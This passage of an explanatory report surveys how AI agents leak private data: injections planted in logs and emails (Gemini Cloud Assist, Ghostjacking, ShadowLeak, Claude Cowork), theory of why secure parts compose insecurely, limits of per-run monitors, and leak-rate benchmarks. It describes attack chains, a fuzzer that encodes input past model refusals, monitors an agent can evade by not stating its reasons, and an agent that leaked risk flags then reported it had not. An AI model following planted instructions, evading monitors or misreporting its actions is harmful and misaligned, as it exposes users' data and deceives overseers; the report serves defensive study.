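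No public record shows that OpenAI finished the fix. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) for developers lists no such fix up to early November, but it mostly covers new features and might omit a repair to the log page. It does record that OpenAI shut down one affected product, the Assistants API, in August and announced in June that it would retire another, Agent Builder.

Developers could not fix OpenAI's log page themselves. Red Hot Cyber's *OpenAI API Logs Vulnerability Exposed* (2026) suggests that they restrict access to the logs and review flagged conversations in an environment that can't make outside requests. The better fix is for the log page to show answers as plain text. This would also help developers, who need to see the image address the model wrote rather than the image itself. Other monitoring products can have similar faults. Grafana Labs, which makes software for displaying such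 records, patched its handling of Markdown images in 2026, though it told SecurityWeek that nobody could have exploited the fault without the user's involvement.

### Log entries that an outsider wrote

The log becomes a source when an AI assistant reads it. Outsiders can write to many logs without an account, because web servers routinely record what visitors send. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes an attack through logs on Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps administrators of Google's cloud services interpret their logs.

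Tenable's researchers sent a web request to a public service that a mock victim ran in Google's cloud, and put instructions for an AI in the field where the visitor's browser identifies itself. The service logged the field, and when the administrator asked Gemini to explain the log entry, Gemini's summary included a link to a phishing page. The administrator would have seen the planted text only by expanding a section called "Additional prompt details". A general question, such as why some users were having trouble with the service, could also make Gemini read the entry.

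The demonstration stopped at the phishing link. Tenable argues that because Gemini had permission to query the company's cloud resources, the planted text could also have instructed it to do so and put the results in a link. That is plausible, but the administrator would still have had to click the link.

Google received the report in December 2024 and had fixed the flaw by 5 March 2025, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025). Google closed the sink by removing working links from log summaries. It left the source open, which makes sense because an accurate log has to include whatever visitors sent.

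A blocked request can reach an assistant in the same way. At a conference in August 2026, the security start-up Tenet demonstrated an attack that works even though Cloudflare's firewall correctly blocks the hostile request, because the firewall also logs it word for word. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that an agent asked to review the event followed the text in the log and redirected the company's domain to the attacker. In another version, using the monitoring service Datadog, the agent sent out cloud credentials. The attacker needed a key to submit log entries in that version, but Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys exposed on the public web.

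The Cloudflare attack worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. The same model did far better in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which tested eight models five times on each of 32 hostile texts planted in cloud logs and similar records. Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials.

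The two tests differ enough to explain much of the gap. Shah used a fixed set of texts and counted only exact copies of the planted command. Sonnet 4.6 failed in 19.4% of trials when the count included any dangerous command the model ran after reading the log. Tenet had an AI agent develop an attack by revising the wording each time the target refused. The models tested are older, and newer ones may resist better.

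Shah also found that telling the models to investigate without carrying out fixes reduced the rate to below 2% for every model except Llama. This instruction is an easy precaution against harmful commands, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a leak. An agent that only reads logs still writes a summary, and in Tenable's demonstration the summary was enough to leak data.

### What leak detection can see

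Conventional leak detection looks for unusual traffic. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists typical warning signs:

- a program that doesn't normally use the network starts sending data out
- a program sends far more than it receives, or more than it usually does
- an account uploads files more often than usual

Attackers can avoid standing out by using a web service the company already uses, because the firewall probably permits it and encryption hides the traffic's contents.

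An agent may leak data through an approved host without any of these signs. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The report showed that Cowork had inherited the weakness Rehberger had found in Claude's sandbox. Claude followed hidden instructions in an uploaded file and used the attacker's access key to send a confidential loan estimate to Anthropic's file service, and nobody had to approve the upload.

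A monitor on the company's network would have detected an encrypted connection from a Claude product to Anthropic. Claude has to send data to Anthropic to work at all, so uploading to that host was normal, and a single document is not a large upload. If the company's network gateway had been set up to decrypt traffic, it could have read the access key. But to recognize the leak, the company would also have needed to know whose account the key belonged to, which Anthropic knew and the company probably did not.

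Anthropic later fixed this in a part of the system where the necessary information was available. According to InfoQ (2026), a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now accepts only the access token that Anthropic issued for that session, much as Rehberger had suggested.

Sometimes the request that leaks the data never crosses the company's network. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers information and writes reports. The user had connected it to Gmail, and one email with hidden instructions made the agent put an employee's name and address into a URL and open it. OpenAI's servers made the request, so security tools on the customer's gateway, computers and browsers could not inspect it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

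What a company could observe on its own network differs widely among these leaks.

| Leak | What the company's network would carry | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | An encrypted upload to Anthropic | Whose account received the file |
| EchoLeak | An image request to a Teams host | The Teams server's own request to the attacker |
| ShadowLeak | The user's ordinary ChatGPT session | The request that contained the data |
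| OpenAI log page | A request from a developer's browser to an unfamiliar website | The user's conversation that produced the address |

The log page leak is the easiest of these to notice because the request went straight to the attacker's website. It would still be hard to interpret, because the request came from a developer's computer, perhaps days after the employee's question. An investigator might reasonably start by asking which websites the developer had visited.

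### What a log has to record

To reconstruct a path afterwards, an investigator needs to know where each piece of the context came from, what the final request contained, and which component sent it. In the office assistant, the records for the contract leak would look roughly like this:

| Record | Entry for the contract leak | What an investigator couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of each passage | An email from outside the company, found by the mail search, and a memo from the private files | How the instructions got in, and which secret was exposed |
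| Final request | The full address of the image, including the part that identifies the image host's customer | What left, and who received it |
| Issuing component | The employee's browser, displaying a particular answer | Which component to repair, and whose other records to check |

The log has to record a text's origin when the text enters the context, since a memory or summary may later omit it. The log should also contain the final request as sent, because a filter or proxy may have changed what the model wrote. If a server fetches a second address, as Teams did in EchoLeak, that request needs its own entry with a reference to the first. The company may have to ask the server's owner for the record of that second request.

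OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still marked as in development, describe a record of a call in which a model writes an answer or requests a tool. Greptime describes a separate record for retrieval. But a browser loads the images in a finished answer after the model call has ended, so even a complete set of these records could omit the request that leaked the data. The application would have to record the external URLs in each answer it displays and link them to the model call.

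Such a detailed log is also a valuable collection of secrets. To limit this, the log can store a reference to the exact version and passage of a private file instead of the text itself, so that an investigator still needs permission to open the file. It is better to copy an outsider's text in full, because the outsider may later remove it or, as in Paul's attack, show it only to the agent.

The final request is harder to store safely because it may contain the secret itself. A log could keep a fingerprint of the address, which is a short code computed from it, and an investigator could check whether an address containing a suspected secret produces the same code. But anyone who obtained the log and knew the rest of the address could find a short secret, such as a six-digit security code, by trying every possibility. Computing the fingerprint with a secret key that is stored elsewhere prevents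 this. The investigator still has to guess what leaked before checking it, so a company may prefer to store the full address encrypted and let very few people decrypt it.

Records can also go missing unnoticed. In February 2026, OpenAI discovered, after a customer had noticed, that some events had been missing from its API audit logs since it moved part of the system to a new service. Engineers fixed the fault the same day, but only later events were recorded as a result. OpenAI (2026) attributes the loss to a missing setting and admits that it had no alert for a fall in the number of events. A company can catch such gaps sooner by regularly comparing the number of model calls with the number of records, and by sending a harmless test request through each sink to check that it appears in the log.

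## Why secure parts do not make a secure whole

Many agent leaks happen because, as in the office assistant, no component's specification contains the rule that private data must not reach an outsider. But even when every component has its own confidentiality guarantee, that guarantee may fail once the components are connected.

### When no component has the rule

The missing rule is an end-to-end property, meaning it applies to the whole route from source to sink. CPS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies* describes securing such properties in systems built from separate components as a central challenge for trustworthy computing.

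A little logic shows why testing the parts harder doesn't help. Call the office assistant's five specifications g₁ to g₅, and call the missing rule G. Correct parts guarantee a secure assistant only if

(g₁ and g₂ and g₃ and g₄ and g₅) ⇒ G

where the arrow means "implies". The leak of the contract price is a case in which all five specifications hold and G fails, so the implication is false. Further tests of the parts would only confirm five statements that were already true.

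Adding defences one at a time can still leave data exposed. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out that each privacy defence protects data in only one place. Training a model not to memorise personal details doesn't stop a search from returning too many files, and access control on the search doesn't protect a password that a developer has put in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). They conclude that privacy has to be evaluated across the whole application.

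Designers can fix this by writing G down and strengthening the specifications until they imply it. For example, they could require the answer window to load only images that the application's own code chose without using the answer.

Engineers reason this way about many other requirements. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes a principle, due to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, for working out from the specifications of a system's parts whether the whole system meets its own specification. The principle covers requirements that one can check on each run of the system separately, such as "the window never contacts a host that isn't on the list", but confidentiality, strictly defined, is not such a requirement.

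### When connecting the parts destroys the guarantee

The strict definition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. SRI, whose researchers developed the theory, explains in *Computer security theory of noninterference* that one party does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other sees afterwards.

To state this exactly, divide the users of a system into High users, who handle secrets, and Low users, who must not learn them. Let w be the sequence of everybody's inputs, purge(w) the same sequence with the High inputs removed, and out(w) what the Low users see. The system has noninterference if, for every w,

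out(w) = out(purge(w))

In the office assistant, the private files would be High inputs and the requests that reach the image host would be Low outputs. The assistant would satisfy noninterference if the host received the same requests whether or not the memo with the price existed.

This formula works for a system that always responds to the same inputs in the same way. If the system behaves partly at random, the secret inputs must instead not affect which public outputs can occur. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting two systems that each have such a property can produce a system that lacks it.

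UC Davis' lecture notes *Outline for May 19, 1997* (1997) give an example with two machines. Machine A receives secret messages from a user and exchanges a random number of secret messages with its surroundings. When A stops, it publicly outputs whether the total number of secret messages was even or odd. An observer learns nothing about the user from this, because the random messages could have made the total even or odd whatever the user did. Machine B works the same way, except that it has no user of its own, and it is also secure by itself.

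Connecting the two machines lets them exchange messages with each other. If the user sends h messages and the machines exchange m messages, A outputs whether h + m is even or odd, and B outputs whether m is even or odd.

| User's messages (h) | Messages between A and B (m) | A announces | B announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Even | Even |
| 2 | 5 | Odd | Odd |
| 3 | 4 | Odd | Even |
| 3 | 5 | Even | Odd |

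The announcements agree when h is even and differ when it is odd, so the observer always learns one bit about the user's secret messages. Neither machine would have revealed that bit alone.

Each machine hid its secret inputs behind a random number, but connecting the machines let the observer see the effect of the same random number twice. Something similar can happen with encryption. A backup tool can publish properly encrypted files without revealing their contents, and a log of the random keys doesn't reveal them either, but an outsider who gets both can read the files.

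Secure parts can leak a secret together even without randomness. In *Lecture #16*, Bishop (2009) describes three programs, two that only write and one that only reads. The writers receive no inputs, so they have no secrets to reveal, and the reader has no outputs, so it can't reveal any. Each writer puts a message into its own one-message buffer and has to wait for the reader to remove it before adding a second. After adding its second message, the first writer posts a 0 on a public channel, while the second writer posts a 1. The reader looks at a secret bit and empties the first writer's buffer if the bit is 0 and the second writer's if it is 1. Only that writer can continue, so the secret bit appears on the public channel even though no message between the programs contained it.

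McLean explains why the usual rules for combining specifications fail here. A system in which any public output can occur with any secret input is secure, because the outputs reveal nothing about the inputs. If we keep only the runs in which every secret input reappears as the next public output, the resulting system leaks every secret input, even though the secure system could also produce each of those runs. So no list of acceptable runs can define confidentiality, which depends on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Connecting two machines also discards runs. In the parity example, it removes all those in which A and B would have counted different numbers of exchanged messages.

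Later work found conditions under which confidentiality survives composition. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when the components have no feedback between them. The parity example has feedback because messages travel in both directions. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed a stronger property called restrictiveness, which a system has whenever all its connected parts have it. Stronger properties can be too strict, however. Bishop discusses one that survives composition but also rules out some obviously safe systems, including one that only copies public information to the secret side.

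An agent is full of feedback, since each tool's result goes back into the model's context for the next call. But leaks such as EchoLeak happened because no component enforced the end-to-end rule, not because of the effect McCullough described. None of the components in that chain had anything like noninterference to lose, and a useful assistant's model can't have it, because its answers are supposed to depend on the user's private files. McCullough's result instead shows why it may not be enough for a company to have every supplier certify that its component keeps secrets, and then connect the certified components freely. The certificates would have to cover a property that still holds when the components are connected.

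### Computing what a combination can reach

Simpler mathematics is enough to describe the lethal trifecta. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) models an AI system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule has one or more preconditions and adds new capabilities only when all its preconditions are present. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a starting set is safe if the rules never lead from it to a forbidden one.

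To find out where a starting set A leads, one applies the rules repeatedly:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with the results of every rule whose preconditions are all in Cᵢ

The process stops when another round adds nothing. The final set is a fixed point of the rules, and Spera calls it the closure of A.

For the office assistant, five capabilities are enough:

- P: private data can enter the context
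- U: an outsider's text can enter the context
- E: the answer window can send requests that an outsider can read
- D: an outsider can direct what the model writes about private data
- L: private data reaches an outsider, which is forbidden

There are two rules. P and U together give D, and D and E together give L.

| Starting set | After round 1 | After round 2 | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, U | P, U, D | No change | No |
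| P, E | No change | No change | No |
| U, E | No change | No change | No |
| P, U, E | P, U, E, D | P, U, E, D, L | Yes |

No two of the trifecta's properties are enough to cause a leak, although P and U together let an outsider influence an answer that the employee reads. With all three, the leak occurs in two rounds.

Spera's central theorem is that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule with two preconditions, one from each set. In the table, the set containing P and U and the set containing only E are each safe, but their combination is unsafe. This could not happen if every rule had a single precondition, because one of the original sets could already reach anything the combined set could.

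Spera says this is "not a new mathematical observation". Similar results exist in logic programming and the theory of concurrent processes, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine harmless privileges. Spera claims that the method is useful for AI agents, which seems fair because the calculation is easy to do and hard to dispute once people agree on the rules.

It also shows why one should count properties instead of tools. The office assistant's mail search supplies both P and U, because a mailbox contains both confidential messages and emails from strangers. With only the mail search and the answer window, the first round gives P, U and E, the second adds D, and the third adds L. If a designer removed the file search to break up the trifecta, the assistant could still leak one email by following instructions in another, as Superhuman's did.

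The result depends entirely on the rules, and writing them is the hard part. A reviewer of Copilot who listed Bing as one of Microsoft's own hosts, and didn't know that it fetches pictures from outside addresses, would have left out E and concluded that the system was safe. The model also doesn't account for probability, so an injection that works once in a thousand attempts counts the same as one that always works. This caution is reasonable when reviewing a system's design, but the model can't show which of two unsafe designs is worse.

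Another of the paper's claims, about minimal unsafe sets, appears to be mistaken. These sets are unsafe but would become safe if any one member were removed. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would probably make it infeasible for large systems. But by the paper's own definitions, one can decide this by computing the closure of the set and then the closure with each member removed in turn, and the paper gives a fast algorithm for closures. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take very long because there may be a huge number of them, but for an assistant with a dozen capabilities, a computer can try all 4,096 combinations.

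### What the 42.6% figure measures

Spera also examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks. In 383 of them, or 42.6%, at least one step needed several earlier capabilities at once. The rate was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other.

This figure does not measure how often combinations are dangerous, because a joint dependency can be harmless. In Spera's own example, an assistant booking a trip to Paris can issue an itinerary only after it has booked both a flight and a hotel. The benchmarks contain no list of forbidden outcomes that these combinations might have reached, and Spera states that the figure doesn't show that any safety incident occurred.

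A task may be unsafe even if its record contains no joint dependency. An agent that searches a mailbox once and displays one answer may have no such dependency between its tools, but the search can return a hostile email and a confidential one together.

The figure is provisional even as a count of dependencies. For the larger benchmark, a program inferred the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the records by hand and agreed well. But one team processed both datasets with the same method, and Spera's planned repetition on two other benchmarks had not produced results. The figure supports the modest conclusion that a reviewer who considers tools one at a time, or draws only a diagram with single arrows between them, will misdescribe a large share of ordinary agent tasks.

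### A leak that no single run reveals

Both the closure calculation and the trifecta describe what a system could do. Many companies rely instead on a guard that monitors what an agent does and approves or blocks each tool call. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a guard can't detect. Its main result applies even to a guard with access to the whole run.

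One example is an assistant that arranges a team meeting. The user allows it to tell others when the user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the slots at 10 and 11 are both free, and another slot is busy. The assistant proposes 10 if the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, but 11 if it is a confidential interview.

Each proposal is acceptable by itself, since it offers a time when the user is free and mentions no reason. But the choice of time depends on the reason, which one can see only by comparing the two runs. If the assistant proposes 11, someone who knows how it chooses can work out that the user has an interview. The pattern could come from an accident in how the model breaks ties, or from an instruction that an outsider planted.

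The rule that the assistant breaks is a relaxed form of noninterference. For any two runs t and t′, it requires that

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the ordinary input, such as the user's request, and hi(t) is the private information that the agent can read. D is the declassification, the part of that private information that the disclosure may depend on. In this case, it is the list of free and busy slots. α(obs(t)) is the part of the agent's message that matters to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reason given. The formula means that the agent must disclose the same thing in any two runs with the same request and the same free and busy slots.

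Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot detect any violation of this rule if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. The rule compares pairs of runs, and a single run is always consistent with itself, so every run complies when considered alone. A monitor that never flags a compliant run therefore never flags anything, however intelligent it is and however much of the run it can see.

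The theorem depends heavily on its condition about false alarms. No single run can break the rule, so any alarm about a single run is false by the theorem's definition, even if the agent really is leaking. Suppose the agent wrote in its notes that it was choosing 11 because of the interview. A monitor that flagged this would be right about the agent, but its alarm would still count as false.

A second theorem is more persuasive because it considers the agent instead of a single run. Suppose one agent picks a free slot at random and another picks 11 whenever there is an interview. When either proposes 11, a monitor that sees only the request, the free and busy slots, and the proposal can't tell which agent made it, so it must either flag the harmless agent or miss the leak. Access to the agent's notes might help in practice, but an agent doesn't have to write down its real reason.

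Comparing runs is difficult because most language models act partly at random. Even the harmless agent will propose different slots in different runs, so one pair of differing runs proves nothing. An auditor would need many runs with each version of the calendar, and would then have statistical evidence rather than certainty. These would have to be test runs, because real ones would send a colleague a new proposal each time.

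The impossibility disappears if the policy leaves the agent no choice. If the agent always had to offer the earliest free slot, a guard could recognize a proposal of 11 as wrong from a single run and block it. That might be acceptable for a scheduling tool, but an assistant that writes prose makes far too many choices for a policy to specify them all.

### What the judges and agents did

Pandey and colleagues tested nine models as guards, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by giving them the steps of such a leak one at a time. Each model judged each of ten versions of the calendar scenario three times. Eight of the nine never blocked a step. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of its 30 trials, but it also did so in 1 of 30 trials in which nothing leaked. All nine models always blocked an obvious violation, in which the agent forwarded information to an outsider.

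When the same models saw both runs together, eight of them recognised the leak in all 30 trials. Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

These results illustrate the theorem more than they test it. A judge that approved the steps of a single run was correct, because that run contained nothing wrong. The paired test also seems too easy. Every pair contained a leak, and the study reports no trials with harmless pairs, so a judge that flagged any difference between two runs would have scored 30 out of 30. The models can evidently detect the leak when shown both runs, but how often they would flag harmless differences is unknown.

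The team also built the scheduling example in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. A guard checked each step's permission, purpose, data origin and consent, and approved all three steps in both runs, although the agent proposed different slots.

The team surveyed six published guard designs, including the information-flow systems FIDES and CaMeL, and found that none compares runs. They read the designs but didn't run the software. The theorem implies that running it could not have revealed a guard that reliably detects this leak without raising false alarms.

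When the researchers tested for this leak in a real agent, using 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (since succeeded by newer models), they found no sign that the hidden reason affected the proposals. With that many runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported a statistically significant leak, but when they read the raw messages, they found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to differ. Anyone who audits agents by comparing runs will face this problem, because generated texts nearly always differ, mostly in ways that don't matter.

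### Leaks that a running total catches

A second calendar experiment examined a failure that is visible within a single run but not in any one action. For example, a user might agree to share two days of availability, and the agent might then answer five emails that each ask about a different day. Each reply discloses little enough to be approved on its own, but together they reveal five days when the user agreed to share two.

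Pandey and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B, a small open model, 60 times on a task of this kind under each of three conditions.

| Guard | Runs that disclosed too much |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the user's purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Also counts what the agent has already disclosed | 0 of 60 |

The check on each action made no measurable difference, which makes sense because every disclosure served the purpose of arranging a meeting. The guard that kept a running total stopped every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another open model, Gemma-4, never disclosed too much under any condition, so the failure depends on the model as well as the guard. A company that tested only Gemma-4 might conclude that it didn't need a running total, then see violations after changing models.

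A running total is easy to add, but one that counted characters would have missed the short download links in the Copilot Cowork attack. And a total that resets with each conversation would miss an outsider who asks one small question every week.

### How much a monitor has to see

Monitoring single runs is still useful despite the theorem about comparing runs, because many leaks are visible in a single run. The amount of evidence needed to detect the leaks described so far varies widely.

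| Leak | What a monitor would have to examine |
|---|---|
| Rovo opens an address containing the text of a ticket | One action |
| An agent discloses more of a calendar than the user allowed | All the disclosures in a run |
| Claude spells out a name by following links | The sequence of links, and the private data in the context |
| An agent chooses a slot because of a hidden reason | Many runs with different reasons |

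A guard that approves each action separately can handle only the first of these well. It would miss leaks such as EchoLeak, because in EchoLeak the data left without a tool call.

The link attack shows how much the theorem depends on requiring zero false alarms. If Claude follows ten links that spell the user's name, that one run does not strictly prove a leak, since an agent choosing links at random could have followed the same ones. But with 27 links on each page, the chance of that is about one in 206 trillion. A monitor that could read the link labels and accepted that tiny risk of a false alarm would catch the leak in one run. This would not work for a choice between two slots, because an agent that leaks nothing would make the suspicious choice half the time. The theorem therefore matters most for very short secrets, such as whether someone has an interview.

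According to Pandey and colleagues, a designer has three ways left to detect a leak of those secrets: accept some false alarms, audit the agent offline with many test runs, or compare runs while the agent is in use. All three have drawbacks, and the last two require someone to decide in advance which differences count.

Preventing such a leak is often easier than detecting it. If ordinary code reads the calendar and gives the agent only a list of free and busy slots, the agent receives the same input whether a busy slot is a meeting or an interview, so its choice can't depend on why the slot is busy. Pandey and colleagues compare this to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program separately for each level of secrecy, so that the run that produces public outputs never receives the secrets.

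Hiding why the user is busy also prevents the agent from using that information for legitimate purposes. For example, an assistant that sees only "busy" can't offer to move a routine meeting while leaving an interview alone. A separate run with full access could make such suggestions to the user, while the restricted run writes to other people.

The restriction also has to cover the restricted run's other sources, such as its memory and the mailbox, which may contain the interview invitation.

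## How often tool combinations leak

Researchers chose or built most of the leaks described so far because they worked, so those cases can't show how common such leaks are. Several groups have tried to measure this since 2025, and their results range from under 1% to 94%, largely because they counted different things.

### Chains an attacker could use

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol, and users can combine servers from different suppliers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers for three capabilities that closely match the lethal trifecta: fetching text that an outsider may have written, reading private data, and sending text to an outside destination.

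A language model and human reviewers first picked out 5,666 candidate tools based on their descriptions. The researchers then ran these tools in a real agent and confirmed that 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools, had at least one of the capabilities. Those tools came from 370 servers, or 27.2% of all servers, but only two servers had all three capabilities.

The trifecta rarely comes from one server, and a user is more likely to create it by connecting several. The published totals imply about a 21% chance that ten of these servers, installed at random, would together have all three capabilities. People don't choose servers at random, so the real figure could be quite different. The census probably also missed some tools, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to get.

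The census, like the trifecta itself, covers capabilities rather than actual leaks. Security vendors' surveys of how many products have all three trifecta properties share this limitation, and vendors that sell protection have a reason to count generously. These surveys are at best a rough indication of how often leaks happen.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the tools would leak data in combination by assembling ten chains of three tools each. An agent read outside text containing planted instructions and could act without anyone's approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never leaked data combined a web reader, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers found it hard to make a model use such unrelated tools together.

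Leak rates differed greatly between models. On one chain, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. All three models now have successors. However, the test used only three fixed attack texts, and adaptive attacks have often beaten defences that stopped fixed ones.

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, automated the search for dangerous chains. They ran their program on 20 popular open-source agent applications, which had 998 tools between them and used GPT-5.1 as their model. ChainFuzzer works in four steps:

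1. It scans each tool's code for risky operations, such as running a system command, querying a database or requesting a web address. It keeps the tool only if the tool's input can affect that operation. This left 199 tools.
2. It works backwards to find other tools whose results could reach the risky one. One tool's result may be the next tool's input, or the first tool may save a file that the second reads. A language model then discards sequences that no sensible task would need, which left 2,388 chains.
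3. It writes a request for the agent, observes which tools the agent calls, and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains.
4. It inserts hostile input, either in the user's request or in outside content, and checks whether the input reaches the risky operation. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer splits up or encodes the input and tries again.

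ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of the vulnerabilities (82.7%) needed more than one tool. Testing each tool alone would have missed most of these cases, which is good evidence for testing tools together. But the 365 vulnerabilities end in at most 199 tools, so many of them end in the same tool, and one repair might remove several.

The figures are weaker evidence about data leaks, because Wu and colleagues use "sink" for any risky operation, whether or not data leaves through it. In the 97 cases closest to a leak, hostile input determined which address the software contacted. Even in those cases, the test checked for requests to internal or similarly sensitive addresses, not for private data being sent to an outsider.

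An outsider who can only write to a source also can't exploit most of the vulnerabilities. The hostile input came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content in the other 140. Even those 140 depended on a user request that ChainFuzzer had tuned. In a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the intended chain in 27% of runs before the tuning and 95% afterwards. An outsider can't rewrite the user's request, so they would have to wait for one that happened to fit.

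### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also put private data in the wrong place when nobody is attacking it. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted fake passwords and access keys in the files, databases and web pages of a test system. They gave agents 147 tasks, such as migrating a project or writing a report, and used software to check whether any fake secrets appeared in what the agents wrote elsewhere.

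Some tasks required the agent to copy secrets. For example, an agent told to copy everything in a folder must also copy any keys in it, and GPT-5.4 spread secrets in 81% of such runs. Li and colleagues therefore separately count avoidable copying, which occurs when the task asked only for something like a summary or a script.

| Model | Runs with avoidable copying of a secret |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% |
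| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% |

How often secrets spread depended heavily on the route. Counting all copying, GPT-5.4 spread secrets in 74.4% of runs that moved content from a web page to local storage, but in only 2.6% of runs that turned files into documents. A likely reason is that a web page arrives as one block of text, so the agent has to find and remove the secrets itself, whereas with a database it can leave out the password column.

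A detailed prompt alone, with rules and examples of what to leave out, cut GPT-5.4's avoidable copying from 13.9% to 0.3%. The model still completed about 80% of its tasks usefully, with no visible decline. The same prompt worked less well on other models. In one test environment, it cut total copying of secrets from 24.3% to 1.9% with GPT-5.4, from 47.2% to 12.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 50.9% to 26.9% with MiniMax-M2.7. A short privacy reminder had little effect on any of them. None of these runs included an attacker, and a prompt that makes an agent more careful may not work if an attacker plants text with the opposite instructions.

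These rates could overstate or understate how often leaks happen. The software looked for exact text, so it missed secrets that an agent had reworded or encoded. But many of the copies it counted went to another file on the same computer, where no outsider could read them. The researchers also invented the tasks and ran each one only once per model in each environment.

In June 2026, the AI Safety Institutes of Singapore and Korea examined whether information reached the right person, which searching for fixed text can't show. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe 12 everyday tasks, such as welcoming new employees or handling refunds. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each of three unnamed models, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against yes-or-no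 criteria.

No model was reliably both correct and safe. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, agents met every criterion in 16.7% to 58.3% of runs on Singapore's system and in 15.0% to 35.0% on Korea's. Agents met at least 80% of the safety criteria in every group of runs, so most failures involved only a few criteria.

Agents sometimes completed a task correctly but unsafely. In one task, a customer asked about a late delivery and pressed for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to give. On Singapore's system, two of the three models met every correctness criterion but broke a safety criterion in all ten runs. In a refund task, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, revealed them in its reply, and then reported that it had not. The institutes call these tasks non-adversarial, although a customer who keeps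 asking for confidential information is behaving much like an attacker.

On the same six tasks from Singapore, the best model met every criterion in 58.3% of runs on one system and 35.0% on the other. Nearly all of the gap came from correctness, since the model was fully safe in 100% and 98.3% of runs. Human reviewers agreed with the grading model on 99.3% and 95.6% of the criteria they checked, so the grading was probably not the main problem. The simulated user was less reliable and once invented the details of a flight booking.

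An agent that fails early can look safe because it never reaches the step where it could leak. Baek and colleagues excluded safety criteria that a run had not really tested, which in one group were 19.1% of the total. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), which measures leaks in systems of several cooperating agents, reports leakage between 21.0% and 43.4% with four of the software frameworks tested and below 0.7% with four others. It cautions that a low rate can also mean that the agents passed on wrong values instead of the real ones.

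Newer models still make such mistakes. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models in 12 combinations with agent software, on 936 tasks involving email, documents, calendars and other applications. In one task, a recruiter asked for a short update for a hiring manager on job candidates, and GPT-6 Astra included a candidate's old criminal record from the background check.

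| Model | Tasks with a leak in a single run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% or 43.6%, depending on the agent software |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.9% or 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.3% or 88.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.4% or 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% |

Guo and colleagues rewrote the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for the source's exact wording, and kept only those on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing models on hard cases, but they can't show how often Claude Opus 5 would leak in ordinary office work.

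Leak rates also varied widely with the kind of information. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences they were supposed to protect, but only 17.1% of the credit card details. The two institutes also found that agents usually handled obvious secrets such as passwords well and did worse when the right decision depended on the recipient. A test that plants only passwords and keys could therefore underestimate how much an agent leaks.

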